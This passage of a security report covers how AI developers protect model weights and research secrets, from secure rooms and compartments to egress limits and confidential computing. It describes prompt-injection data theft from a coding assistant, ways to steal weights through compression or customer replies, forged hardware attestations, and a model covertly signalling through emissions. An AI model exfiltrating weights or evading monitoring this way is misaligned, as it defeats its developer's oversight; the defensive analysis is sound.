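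SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) describes a practice called "tenting", in which only people cleared for a project can see its code and data. Tenting also limited who could talk about a project. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model under the codename Strawberry, staff could discuss it only with colleagues who had access too, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. OpenAI said these measures were part of a broader investment in security and were not a response to any one incident.

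The Reuters investigation of November 2026, carried by NDTV, gives a different impression. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that anyone with access to its code could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The company kept most of its code in a single repository, or "monorepo". It had also kept much of its research documentation on the code-hosting service GitHub and the workplace chat service Slack.

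OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the monorepo does not contain all its code, its model weights or other critical details of its models. One of the five sources agreed that the company has restricted access to sensitive work.

The 2025 and 2026 accounts are compatible if OpenAI restricted access to a few important projects and left the rest widely accessible. They do not show how much valuable material is still widely accessible.

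Two break-ins show why that matters. In 2023 an outsider took details of GPT-4 from OpenAI. The company said the hacker had reached only Slack channels open to all staff, which suggests that any employee's login would have given access to those details. The security firm Hacktron AI said that in July 2026 three of its researchers used a rival's AI model to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, and from there reached some internal systems, including the monorepo. OpenAI thanked the researchers and said it had taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks.

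### Internal AI assistants

NDTV notes that the monorepo's size and complexity may once have deterred some attackers, but AI agents can now sift through that much material. Inside a company, an employee who would never have found a restricted design note among millions of files can likewise now get its contents by asking an AI assistant a plain question.

Applying access rules to the assistant's index and stored conversations prevents much of this. The hardest case to fix is an assistant trained on internal documents. A search tool can check a user's permissions before it fetches a file, but nobody can reliably switch off a document's influence on a trained model for only some users.

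Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend, as early as ISL2, reviewing any use of sensitive insights as training data and confining the resulting model to the same security boundary as the data. For a developer with compartments, this means a model trained on one compartment's documents should serve only that compartment's readers. The developer should also filter searches by the user's permissions before the assistant receives any text. Instructing the assistant not to reveal a secret it has already received is much weaker, because a user may persuade it to do so.

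Outsiders can exploit assistants as well. In 2025 a security researcher demonstrated CamoLeak, a flaw in the coding assistant GitHub Copilot Chat that let an attacker extract source code and passwords from a victim's private repositories. The attack used prompt injection, planting instructions in text that the assistant would read. At ISL4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would bar developers who handle sensitive insights from using assistants that send data to an outside company. If the assistant runs locally, the organisation no longer has to trust that company with its data, but the assistant can still show one compartment's work to another.

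Permission checks also don't stop an AI assistant from revealing secrets it infers from documents an employee is allowed to read. For example, an employee may have access to a hardware order, a calendar and a list of cancelled experiments. None of these is sensitive alone, but an assistant that combines them might work out the main idea of the training recipe. Compartment owners should test for this regularly by asking the assistant about their own project from an ordinary employee's account.

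### Papers, talks and interviews

Compartments are of little use if their members describe the work in public. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues introduce formal review of papers and blog posts at ISL4. Their experts were very worried about conference talks, so a developer should start a simpler review before ISL4, at least for people inside a compartment.

The company has to review a paper before the author submits it, because anonymous referees at other organisations will read it months before publication. A reviewer who knows the field should check the details as well as the main idea. A single setting in an appendix can give rivals the missing part of a method they partly know, and a sentence saying that an approach "did not help" can spare them an expensive experiment. The reviewer should also read the paper alongside the company's earlier ones, since two papers that are harmless separately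 may together reveal a result that neither states.

At a conference, questions after the talk and conversation at dinner are riskier than the slides. Speakers should agree with the compartment's owner beforehand on what they will and won't discuss. Press interviews need the same preparation. In a job interview, both the candidate and the interviewer can leak information. A very specific test problem may reveal what the interviewer's company is struggling to solve.

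Review can become a way to bury bad news. A fixed deadline, perhaps two weeks, and a written reason for every refusal would make that harder. Authors should also be able to appeal to someone outside the product team, particularly when a paper describes a danger. (The release of evaluation results raises further problems, which a later section covers.)

### The cost

The most serious drawback of compartmentalisation is that fewer people can notice a mistake. Teams in separate compartments may also run the same failed experiment because they can't read each other's notes, and a researcher may wait a week for an answer that a colleague at the next desk could have given in a minute if allowed to share it.

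There is little evidence of how large these drawbacks are. SiliconANGLE reports that tenting made work across teams harder and slowed development at OpenAI, and quotes one person as saying "you either had everything or nothing". The same person said that access later became more selective, so some of the problems may have come from how clumsily tenting was introduced. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* also describes frustrated teams and slower collaboration, but it covers the same events, so it is not separate evidence.

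Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", according to NDTV. This is his view of what managers will accept, not a measurement of how much speed they would lose. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists how developers can secure their algorithmic secrets as an open question.

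The American atomic bomb project offers evidence of both dangers. The army kept the physics of the bomb from workers at the Oak Ridge uranium plant. Richard Feynman, who went there to help correct the problem, recalled that a visiting physicist had found them storing uranium solution in a way that could have started a chain reaction. At the Los Alamos laboratory, Robert Oppenheimer let scientists discuss their work across groups. This helped them solve problems quickly, but it also helped Klaus Fuchs, a physicist there, pass secrets to the Soviet Union.

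A developer could collect better evidence with little effort by recording how long access requests take, how many the owners refuse, and how many duplicated experiments come to light when a compartment closes. If requests routinely take a week, the developer has probably drawn a boundary in the wrong place.

### Keeping safety reviewers inside

The rules for special access programmes partly solve the Oak Ridge problem. Under a 2013 Department of Defense instruction, employees with audit, investigative or oversight duties "must be deemed to have need to know" if they meet the conditions for access. A programme's managers therefore can't exclude an eligible inspector by arguing that the inspector has no need to see the work.

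An AI developer could adopt the same rule for safety staff. Each compartment would have at least two safety reviewers from its first day. The head of safety would choose them, and the compartment's owner could not remove them. They would read everything, including unfavourable test results. The head of safety would also keep a register of all compartments, because reviewers cannot ask to join a compartment they don't know exists.

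Some dangers appear only when work from two compartments is combined. For example, one team may make a model better at planning over long periods while another gives it wider access to company systems, and neither team's reviewers would see the whole risk. A reviewer who can read everything could see it, but that reviewer is also the most valuable person in the company for a spy to recruit, and the ISL5 rule against belonging to several compartments would forbid the role.

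A small panel could check whether projects in separate compartments are dangerous in combination. Reviewers would send it short descriptions of what each project enables a model to do, leaving out the method. If two descriptions look dangerous together, the panel could give one member temporary, logged access to both compartments. Panel members should undergo the company's strictest vetting, and they need the authority to stop a project because others can easily ignore a warning they aren't allowed to read.

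## Securing buildings, devices and conversations

Besides keeping an access list for each compartment, an organisation has to control the places where people work on its secrets. Otherwise, a stranger could hear a compartment's members through a thin wall or read their whiteboard through a window. American intelligence agencies have detailed rules for such places, and AI developers can copy many of them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the strictest proposal for AI, builds on those rules.

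### The most sensitive room

American officials handle their most closely held intelligence in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), which can be a single room or a whole building. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) set uniform requirements for SCIFs in Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 705, *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010). Even Top Secret material does not necessarily require a SCIF, according to an older military building guide archived by EverySpec.

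The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) gives the construction details. Its suggested standard wall has three layers of plasterboard around a sound-absorbing filling. Builders seal the wall at the top and bottom and paint it from the true floor to the true ceiling, including the part above any ceiling tiles, so that a hole would show. If staff leave secret papers out overnight and the building has no other layer of protection, the wall also needs steel mesh or plywood.

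Staff enter using any two of a badge, a PIN and a physical feature such as a fingerprint. The system must admit no more than one in 10,000 unauthorised people. It cannot secure an empty room on its own, so the last person out sets an alarm and a combination lock. Guards must respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if the papers are in approved safes, or within five if they are not.

Someone outside the room should not be able to understand normal speech inside it. Rooms with loudspeakers or video calls must meet a higher standard, with even loud singing faint or inaudible next door. The Center says its sound rules are not intended to stop deliberate interception with equipment, so a spy with a microphone against the wall might still hear a conversation.

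ICD 705 facilities keep out nearly all personal electronics, although the rule technically requires only a risk assessment. Calculators and receive-only radios count as low risk. Smartphones and anything else with Wi-Fi or Bluetooth count as high risk, and officials can admit them only after reducing the risk to low. Officials review medical devices such as hearing aids individually. The rules also cover desk telephones, because some can transmit sound from the room over the phone line even when the handset is on the hook.

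### TEMPEST

Electronic equipment gives off faint signals that can reveal what it is processing. In 1985 the Dutch engineer Wim van Eck used a modified television to reconstruct the picture on a computer screen from the screen's radio emissions. TEMPEST is the US government's name for the study and prevention of such leaks. It also covers sound and vibration, according to a federal specification on WBDG, an online library of building guidance. For example, the motion sensor in a smartphone can pick up what someone is typing.

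The remedies include distance, filters on cables, masking noise and metal shielding. A government specialist decides whether a SCIF needs shielding against radio signals. If so, builders should install the shielding during the original construction, because adding it later costs significantly more, according to ODNI's *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010).

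Model weights are hard to steal through a machine's emissions because they are so large. At one kilobyte per second, an attacker would need more than 60 years to extract two terabytes of weights, but only a fraction of a second to extract a 32-byte encryption key and a few seconds to extract a page of design notes. Shielding is therefore most useful for protecting short secrets, including the keys that decrypt the weights.

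### What an ordinary office can adopt

A developer could apply the cheaper measures to one or two meeting rooms.

| Government practice | Office version | What can still get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed walls from true floor to true ceiling | Extend the room's walls above the ceiling tiles and seal the gaps | A microphone against the wall |
| Two-factor entry | A badge reader and PIN pad | An insider on the access list |
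| Restrictions on electronics | Phone lockers outside the door | A recorder hidden in the room |
| Masking noise at doors and vents | A noise generator, adjusted by listening from the corridor | A recorder hidden in the room |
| Screens turned away from doors | The same, with polarising privacy filters | Someone standing directly behind the user |
| Alarms with a set response time | An alarm and a guard contract that specifies the time | A daytime theft by someone with a badge |

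A company can take all of these measures without government permission, but an official SCIF needs an accrediting official to sponsor it from the planning stage. A company without a sponsor can copy the construction but cannot get the accreditation. The Center warns that advertisements for prefabricated rooms "built to SCIF standards" may be inaccurate.

Each visitor needs an escort who knows what that visitor may see. In government rooms that store compartmented papers, staff lock away everything the visitor isn't approved to see, and a fully approved person watches the visitor throughout. An office can similarly clear whiteboards and close documents before a visitor arrives. Cleaners and repair workers need the same treatment, but are easy to overlook because they come often and people don't think of them as guests.

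#### Sweeps

In a sweep, specialists search a room for hidden microphones, cameras and transmitters. They scan for radio signals, inspect sockets and furniture, and use a detector that responds to electronic components, even in devices that are switched off. A recorder that only stores sound will not show up on a radio scan. If someone has plugged it in behind a television, as in the OpenAI case, the component detector may not help either, because it also responds to the television, so somebody has to look behind the set.

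Sweeps also show only that a room was clean on the day. A sweep every 90 days has roughly a 2% chance of catching a device that is in place for two days. A company would do better to control who enters, sweep before its most sensitive meetings and after building work, and have someone check the room each morning against photographs of the sockets and the backs of screens. It should also keep sweeps out of the shared calendar.

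#### Storing and destroying media

Staff should keep sensitive papers and removable drives in a safe and record who takes each one. Unencrypted drives are the hardest to dispose of. A strong magnet erases an ordinary hard disk but not the flash memory in solid-state drives and USB sticks. Overwriting a solid-state drive can also miss data in spare areas that the computer cannot reach. The surest method is to grind the drive into particles a few millimetres across or smaller.

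Drives can also go missing between the rack and the shredder. Two employees should watch each drive being destroyed and check its serial number against the register, even if a contractor operates the shredder. Many office printers contain drives too, so employees should remove the drive before returning a leased printer.

### Home and travel

An organisation has little control over an employee's home, where family members can see the screen and a smart speaker may pick up conversations. Staff can reasonably do work graded as low sensitivity there on a company laptop that displays remote files without storing them, but someone could still photograph the screen or overhear a call. Unpublished results on dangerous capabilities, and discussions within a compartment, should stay in the office.

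Hotel staff can enter a traveller's room, and border officers in many countries can search a laptop. A company can limit the information at risk by lending the traveller a "clean" laptop and phone, which hold only what the trip requires and use temporary accounts that cannot reach the main network. After the trip, the company closes the accounts and wipes or discards the devices. The Center permanently bars a portable device from SCIFs if its owner has left it unattended abroad, since an inspection might miss a careful modification. A developer could apply the same rule to its own secure rooms.

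### The SL5 Standard

Thiergart and colleagues work with the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025. Its technical track has about 100 people from AI developers, government security and data-centre companies. The group wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to.

The SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026; web edition, updated in June) is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53 with 43 controls in ten families. This first revision is a preliminary draft that concentrates on facilities, hardware and workforce, because a developer has to prepare these years ahead. A developer would need many other controls to reach SL5.

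#### The wider network and the weight enclaves

The SL5 Network is a private network with no connection to the internet, where a developer would build, train and internally use its most capable models. It can link several sites through encrypted lines. All its equipment, including the desks where people log in, must be in "Red Zones" built to the relevant parts of ICD 705. Staff enter a Red Zone through a small chamber with two interlocking doors, which stops anyone from following them in.

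Within this network, weight enclaves hold the machines with direct access to the protected weights. Each enclave must fit inside one facility and runs only software that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed. Hardware limits how much data can leave, and larger transfers must go on encrypted drives.

For example, a researcher with a new training method would write the code at a Red Zone desk, try it on a less sensitive model in the wider network, and submit it for testing and signing. The enclave would then run it on the protected model and send back only the results. The researcher could not log in to the enclave to change the code, which might be frustrating.

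This design is intended for a developer that is close to automating its own AI research and would gain more from using the model internally than from selling it. It does not suit a developer that needs to sell online access to the same model. The restrictions might also rule out training one model across several sites, which Thiergart and colleagues list as a major open question.

#### Three controls in detail

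NIST's control PE-2(3) restricts unescorted access to a facility and lets each organisation choose who qualifies, for example people with a clearance or a need for access. Thiergart and colleagues limit it to holders of SenL-5, the highest of their five sensitivity levels for private staff, and require two authorised people to be present at all times. A SenL-5 holder must continuously escort anyone else, and the organisation logs what that person does. Keeping two authorised people in one room around the clock would take at least nine employees on 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays and illness.

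Read literally, the draft control would require an escort for every ordinary researcher at work, because SenL-5 is for custodians of the weights but every desk on the wider network is in a Red Zone. A later revision could fix this by setting a lower requirement for Red Zones that contain no enclave.

NIST's original SC-15(3) control requires organisations to disable or remove cameras, microphones and conferencing equipment from the systems and secure areas they specify. The SL5 version applies to every device in every Red Zone and also bans wireless equipment, so technicians must physically remove or disable the wireless parts and connect everything by cable. These restrictions would stop an attacker from turning a hacked laptop into a listening device, but researchers would have to leave the Red Zone to join a video call.

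NIST's SA-4 requires buyers to write security requirements into their purchasing contracts, and the SL5 version adds two. First, chip makers must build in specified security features, which the buyer has to request before the makers finalise the chip's design. Second, machines that process protected models in an enclave must sit in shielded racks that reduce radio emissions by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power, across a wide range of frequencies. The shielding is meant to prevent spying from outside and to stop an advanced model from sending out a hidden message by varying its machine's emissions, which may be possible. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether the racks need the full 100 decibels, so a developer should settle that question before ordering thousands of them.

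#### Who certifies the result

The developer's own chief security officer or site security manager, rather than a government official, would certify that a facility meets the standard. Thiergart and colleagues question whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance. They also doubt that private vetting is enough against the strongest states, even though SenL-5 staff would give interviews and undergo fresh checks every 13 months. An outside assessor would help with certification, but vetting may need government involvement.

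The task force is building mock SL5 data centres with leading developers, according to *Guy*, a profile of one team member by the research programme MATS. Developers aiming below SL5 may soon have more suitable guidance, as a NIST workshop agenda (2026) lists a RAND standard for SL3 and a CAISI framework for data-centre security alongside the SL5 overlay.

### Data centres and offices

A data centre that holds weights is comparatively easy to isolate. Few people need to go inside, researchers can send it work remotely, and its secrets are on machines that the developer can lock up and count. Radio emissions are the main exception, because current data-centre standards rarely recommend adequate protection against them outside classified sites, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*.

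An office is harder to protect because its purpose is to let people exchange ideas. Researchers talk in corridors, draw on whiteboards, leave results on their screens and go home remembering what they learned. A developer can't seal off the whole building without losing much of its value, but it can restrict the most sensitive conversations to a few secure rooms. These rooms need to be convenient and available, or people will talk in places like the café instead.

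Data halls and staff areas can share a building. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee plans to build a computing facility of about 329,000 square feet to ICD 705, with two data halls next to a three-storey staff area. Building the staff area to that standard would be excessive for an AI developer that wanted to protect only its weights, but it makes more sense for one whose insights are as valuable as its weights.

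### Costs and early decisions

SCIF construction costs up to $1,000 per square foot, according to *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction* in the trade magazine *Area Development*. At that rate, a 400-square-foot meeting room could cost $400,000. This is for government-grade work, and the office measures described above should cost far less.

Builders and materials may also become scarce. In January 2025 the Director of National Intelligence required all SCIFs and special access programme facilities in the US to meet ICD 705 by the end of 2028, according to the Security Industry Association (2026). Area Development expects longer waits for vault doors and specialised hardware, and says contractors will have to strip some existing rooms to the shell to add radio shielding. AI developers preparing for SL5 by 2028 or 2029 would compete for the same suppliers.

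Some critics think the government spends too much on these facilities. Spangler and Adler, in *Imperatives for Meeting Risk Management and Efficiencies Goals for Industry Classified Facilities*, accuse officials of "vulnerability chasing" and call for cost-effective risk management instead. A private developer has more freedom to weigh each measure against the attacker it expects, and it should do so before designing the building. The main decisions are:

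- **What the building will protect.** Thiergart and colleagues would apply different parts of ICD 705 depending on whether a developer is worried only about theft of weights and keys, or also about sabotage and stolen insights.
- **Whether people will talk there.** A locked store where nobody discusses secrets needs no soundproofing, but a room for video calls needs the higher sound standard.
- **How staff will store papers and drives.** Leaving them out overnight requires a faster alarm response and, in some buildings, stronger walls.
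- **Who the neighbours are.** A hostile tenant on the other side of a wall has more time to listen than a passer-by. A site in the middle of a building that the developer already controls may also allow lighter construction.
- **Where pipes, ducts and cables will run.** Each one makes a hole in the wall and can carry sound or signals out.
- **How large each weight enclave must be.** An enclave cannot extend into a second facility, so the site needs enough space and electricity for the largest training run the developer expects to do there.
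- **Whether the developer will ever want official accreditation.** If so, it needs a government sponsor to approve the design before construction starts, and normally has to use American companies whose workers are citizens, permanent residents or others with protected status.

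## Technical controls on model weights, code and networks

Technical controls are needed to protect weights from someone who reaches the servers over a network, because a secure building does not stop them. This section covers the controls in roughly the order they apply: when the developer stores the finished file, copies it to other machines, gives staff and software access to it, and loads it into the processors that run the model for users. Most of the controls come from RAND's 2024 study of model weights.

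### Listing every copy

A thief can steal a model by taking a forgotten copy of its weights, even if the developer guards the main copy well. An inventory of the weights should record where each copy is, who is responsible for it, why it exists and when to delete it. It should include checkpoints, backups, versions adapted for a customer and versions compressed to lower running costs, because a thief could use any of them.

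RAND's SL2 allows researchers to copy weights to other servers, but the developer must either block copies that break its storage rules or regularly search the network for them. At SL3, the weights must stay in a few centrally managed places, such as one each for training, research and the public product, and researchers cannot add another. The SL3 rule is easier to enforce because a search can miss a file that someone has renamed, converted to another format or put on a system the search doesn't cover.

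An inventory is more useful if the developer can match a stolen copy to an entry in it. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested a hidden watermark for this purpose in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. They encoded when and where a copy was made through tiny changes to selected weights in one layer of the model. The mark took a tenth of a second to add and survived a short period of further training. They did not test whether a thief looking for the mark could remove it. A watermark can help investigators find the server that leaked the weights, but it can't recover them.

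### Encryption in storage and between machines

Encryption makes a stolen drive, a lost backup or a tapped cable useless to anyone without the key. RAND asks for encryption of at least 256-bit strength from SL2 upward, with the keys held in a separate management system that releases them only after authentication. RAND's checklist *Securing the AI Lifecycle* includes the same basic measures: encryption in storage and in transit, storage on servers rather than staff devices, and role-based access.

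With encryption, the developer must protect a 32-byte key as carefully as a file of terabytes, because anyone who obtains the key and an old backup has the model. Different people should therefore administer the keys and the backups. Changing the key later protects new copies, but a thief who already has an encrypted copy and the old key can still decrypt it.

Thiergart and colleagues propose encrypting traffic between sites with two devices in series, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. They are unsure whether even this would protect a long-distance line against a leading state.

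Encryption often does not extend inside the data centre. *CloakLM* (2026), a study of theft from the servers that run models for users, describes weights travelling unencrypted between a server's main processor and its graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the calculation. The weights also occupy large continuous blocks of memory, which the software reads in a predictable order, so an intruder can find them easily. The attack might come from another customer's compromised machine on the same infrastructure, a malicious GPU on the same internal network, or a person with physical access to the servers.

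### Interfaces that do not hand over the file

At SL3, RAND applies least privilege strictly. It denies even authorised staff direct access to the file and offers three ways for them to work without it:

- A narrow service runs the model for them. For ordinary use it takes text in and gives text out. For further training it accepts inputs and corrections and returns only the results that the training method needs.
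- A restricted server lets them run any code they like on the weights, but allows very little data out.
- An isolated room lets them work freely on machines with no network connection, and nobody may carry electronic devices in or out.

The narrow service can leak the weights through a function that looks harmless. RAND gives the example of code that returns a single weight. One weight is worthless, but someone could call the function repeatedly until they had them all. Reviewers therefore have to consider what a function would reveal after a million calls as well as after one. At SL4 the interface moves onto specialised hardware that cannot run arbitrary programs, which makes it much harder for an intruder to add their own function.

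RAND also notes that popular tools for debugging and interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model) fit none of the three options, because they assume full access to the weights. Safety researchers rely on these tools. If a developer adopts this control without building these researchers a restricted server or an isolated room, it will either shut them out or grant them an exception that an attacker would look for.

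RAND suggests limiting access to the restricted server to 100 people, access to the isolated network to 50, and the ability to copy the weights to 20. Some of its experts thought the weights could not be secure unless the total number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. This disagreement matters less with a better interface, because fewer people then need direct access to the weights.

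### Approval by two people

Requiring a second approver guards against both stolen logins and bribed employees. RAND would require several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, to approve each full copy of the weights, and two people to approve any change to sensitive code. The rule for code is as important as the rule for copies, because someone who cannot open the weights may still be able to alter a program that has access to them.

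This control fails if approvers agree to everything, which becomes likely when they get forty requests a day. It also fails if the system has a way around it, such as a "force submit" button for emergencies, or if an attacker controls two employees' machines and can both propose a change and approve it. At SL4, RAND addresses the last problem with a wait of at least 24 hours before a change to the weight interface takes effect, so that other staff have time to notice and block it. The wait would also delay urgent repairs, so an emergency procedure that skips it should require more approvers than the normal one.

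### Allow-lists for software

An allow-list blocks every program the organisation has not approved, including malware that nobody has seen before. Antivirus software, by contrast, traditionally looks for programs known to be harmful. Allow-lists are particularly suited to servers that hold weights, because such a server does one job and its list can be short. A researcher's laptop needs a much longer list that changes constantly.

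An attacker can still exploit a flaw in an approved program or use an approved scripting tool to run their own commands. A supplier's update may also contain malicious code despite having a valid signature. From SL3, RAND recommends that the security team frequently compare the software on its systems with a protected reference copy. This should reveal tampering after installation, but not malicious code that was already in the supplier's program.

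Thiergart and colleagues describe what they call a composition attack on AI chips, in which an attacker combines several individually approved operations to extract data. Current chips have no mechanism to prevent this. One possible remedy is to permit only larger, fixed blocks of operations that reviewers have checked individually and in combination, but this would add work for software engineers.

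### Separate networks

Isolating the machines that hold model weights removes routes an attacker could take from an employee's email to the weights. At SL3, RAND calls for storing weights on machines that are used for nothing else and not shared with any other organisation. At SL4, the machines must be physically separate from the outside world except for a few defined connections. RAND suspects that a standard cloud service cannot provide this separation. At SL5, only the copies of the weights that serve users may have any outside connection.

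Even an isolated network has to accept inputs such as new code, software updates and training data, any of which can carry an attack. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding outside data in a staging area for automatic screening and human review, but they acknowledge that nobody can yet reliably detect material prepared by a sophisticated attacker.

A model that the public uses over the internet cannot be isolated, and in 2024 RAND did not believe that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. The developer therefore has to assume that someone may get in, and concentrate on limiting what that person can take out.

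### Limits on egress

Egress is data leaving a protected network. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing the text that models produce, explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, a thief cannot have taken more than that, whatever method they used. Limiting egress therefore protects even against flaws unknown to the defender, provided the thief cannot raise the limit. To prevent that, RAND would enforce the limit in hardware at SL4, for example with cables that cannot carry more data.

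A model with a trillion parameters, or weights, stored at one byte each takes up 8 × 10¹² bits. A line that carries 1 megabit (10⁶ bits) per second needs 8 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 93 days, to send them. The table compares this with the times for smaller versions of the same model and for a 5-kilobyte note.

| What leaves | Size in bits | At 1 megabit per second | At 100 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
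| Weights at 8 bits each | 8 × 10¹² | 93 days | 22 hours |
| Weights at 4 bits each | 4 × 10¹² | 46 days | 11 hours |
| Weights at 1.15 bits each | 1.15 × 10¹² | 13 days | 3 hours |
| A 5-kilobyte note | 4 × 10⁴ | 0.04 seconds | 0.0004 seconds |

At the lower rate, a security team has three months to notice the theft of the full weights. The note would be gone before anyone could react, and a limit low enough to delay it much would make the network useless. Egress limits therefore protect weights but not algorithmic insights or test results, whose protection depends on compartments, careful staff and secure rooms.

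#### What compression changes

A thief can steal model weights in compressed form. Brown and colleagues reasoned that a thief can compress them further than existing methods do, because those methods have to leave the model ready to run, whereas a thief can repair a damaged copy afterwards with more training. They compressed a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 16 bits per weight to 1.15. After the repair, it scored 54.9% on a general-knowledge test, against 56.5% for the original.

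The 13 days in the table comes from that result, which may not hold for a model hundreds of times larger. A 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 70.5% to 61.2% at 2.26 bits per weight, although it also received much less repair training. Brown and colleagues found signs that larger models compress better, including one with 70 billion parameters, but for that model they measured only how much the weights had changed, not how well it still worked. Developers should plan for 13 days but treat the figure as uncertain.

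RAND allowed for much of this in 2024, when it advised developers to assume 4 bits per weight and to set limits as if the model were at least ten times smaller than it is, partly because a fraction of a model might be dangerous by itself. Under that rule, the 93 days become about nine, which is fewer than if the model were compressed to 1.15 bits per weight.

Defences that alter the weights have been less successful. Brown and colleagues trained a model to resist compression, but this made it only 3–10% harder to compress. They also examined a scheme that keeps rearranging the weights so that pieces stolen at different times do not fit together. They found that an attacker could largely undo the rearrangement for a single layer, though recovering a whole model that way looked much harder.

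#### What several channels change

If a thief can use ten connections at 1 megabit per second each, the transfer takes 32 hours instead of 13 days. The limit must therefore apply to the total across all connections, including backup lines and those administrators use for maintenance.

Individual quotas can add up to a complete copy of a model. RAND's example for SL3 suggests a monthly quota of 1 gigabyte for each approved researcher, with at most 50 accounts. One dishonest researcher could take 12 gigabytes a year, or about 1% of a one-terabyte model. Someone who controlled all 50 accounts could take 500 gigabytes in ten months, enough for a complete copy at 4 bits per weight. The quotas are safe only if the whole group has a limit below the sum of the individual quotas. RAND's general rule for this interface implies such a limit, because it allows less than 1% of the weights a year in total.

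Model weights can also leak through customer accounts. Brown and colleagues modelled a thief who has broken into a server and hides pieces of the weights in replies to many fake accounts. On assumptions that favour the thief, stealing a model the size they assumed for GPT-4 through text alone would take more than 16 years, or about six months after heavy compression. If each account also received one image a day, the theft would take about four months without the compression and four days with it. A developer that sells images, sound or video should therefore generate them on machines separate from those that hold the language model's weights, with a low-bandwidth connection between the two.

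#### Whether a working product can live with the limit

RAND suggests that a protected site at SL4 should output no more than about 5% of the size of the weights per year. For the one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or roughly 13 kilobits per second. If each user receives ten pages of plain text a day, as Brown and colleagues assume, the site could serve about 4,600 people, while a popular product has millions of users. Spreading users over many sites does not solve the problem, because twenty sites with a 5% allowance each could together leak the whole model in a year.

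RAND's experts argued heatedly about this control. Some thought it extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Based on the arithmetic, such a limit seems practical for a model that a few hundred researchers use internally, but not for a mass-market chatbot unless the developer can reduce the amount of data it sends.

Developers can reduce the amount of data that leaves in several ways. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* notes that ordinary text compresses much better than weights do, so compressing replies before they leave lets the developer set a tighter limit on outgoing data without turning users away. It also suggests having a weaker model write the replies and consult the most capable model through questions whose answers take only a few bits. Thiergart and colleagues would remove a model's working notes and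 summarise experimental results before anything crosses the boundary. These methods depend on the weights being much larger than the output, so egress limits would lose most of their value if small models became dangerous.

### Confidential computing

Encryption in storage protects weights only until a machine decrypts them for use. Confidential computing uses hardware features to protect data during use, even from the people who run the machine. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes one such setup, which combines an Intel processor with NVIDIA GPUs. The processor encrypts the memory of the customer's virtual machine with keys that the server's own operating system never holds. The GPUs extend this protection to their own memory and to their links with the processor and each other.

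A developer that runs its model on rented machines can send the weights in encrypted form and keep the key. The machine then produces an attestation, a signed statement identifying its hardware and software. The developer's key server releases the key only if the signature is valid and the hardware and software match an approved configuration. The machine decrypts the weights inside a protected area, which prevents the cloud company's administrators, other customers on the same hardware, and an intruder who has taken over the host's operating system from reading them.

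The slowdown is now small. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports less than 7% for an 8-billion-parameter model and almost none for a 70-billion-parameter one. But it also notes that manufacturers have pursued low overhead even when doing so weakens resistance to physical attack.

#### Physical attacks on the hardware

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues built a device for less than $1,000 that sits between a server's processor and its memory and records the encrypted traffic. An earlier study had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. They used patterns in the traffic to recover the secret keys that Intel machines use to sign attestations, even on a fully updated machine. With those keys they could forge an attestation, and they also passed NVIDIA's check while running programs with no protection. They also extracted secret keys from AMD's equivalent technology.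 The Hacker News (2025) reports that two attacks published shortly before, Battering RAM and WireTap, worked on an older type of memory, and that TEE.fail was the first to work on the current type, DDR5.

The forged attestation is the worst part for the model's owner, because the key server in the example above would accept it and send the key to a machine the thief controls.

The attack requires physical access to a server and control of its operating system, so a hacker working only remotely cannot use it. Intel and AMD do not claim that their products stop physical attacks, and Intel has indicated that it cannot fix the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. Chuang and colleagues recommend accepting attestations only from machines in secure locations, or only from individual processors on an approved list. Confidential computing therefore supplements guards, locks and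 cameras but does not replace them. It is weakest on hardware in a building that the developer has no reason to trust, which is where the developer might want it most.

#### What would make it strong enough

RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the right next step for protecting weights. In 2024 RAND set three conditions for it at SL4. The hardware must resist physical attack. The key that encrypts the weights must originate in the protected area and never leave it. Only audited, signed code may run there, with no output except the model's response. The condition on code matters because a badly written program inside the protected area could send the weights out even if the hardware were secure.

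GPUs did not meet the physical condition in 2024, and Thiergart and colleagues found in March 2026 that commercial products still excluded physical attacks from the threats they protect against. They also point out that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on the main processor's protected area, which TEE.fail broke into, to isolate their memory and verify code. They want AI chips that can independently refuse access and possibly erase their secrets if someone tampers with them. Buyers would test a sample of chips before accepting a delivery. In January 2026, the UK government still listed verifiable confidential computing, copy protection for weights and better monitoring of the links between AI chips as research subjects.

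### Copying a model through its answers

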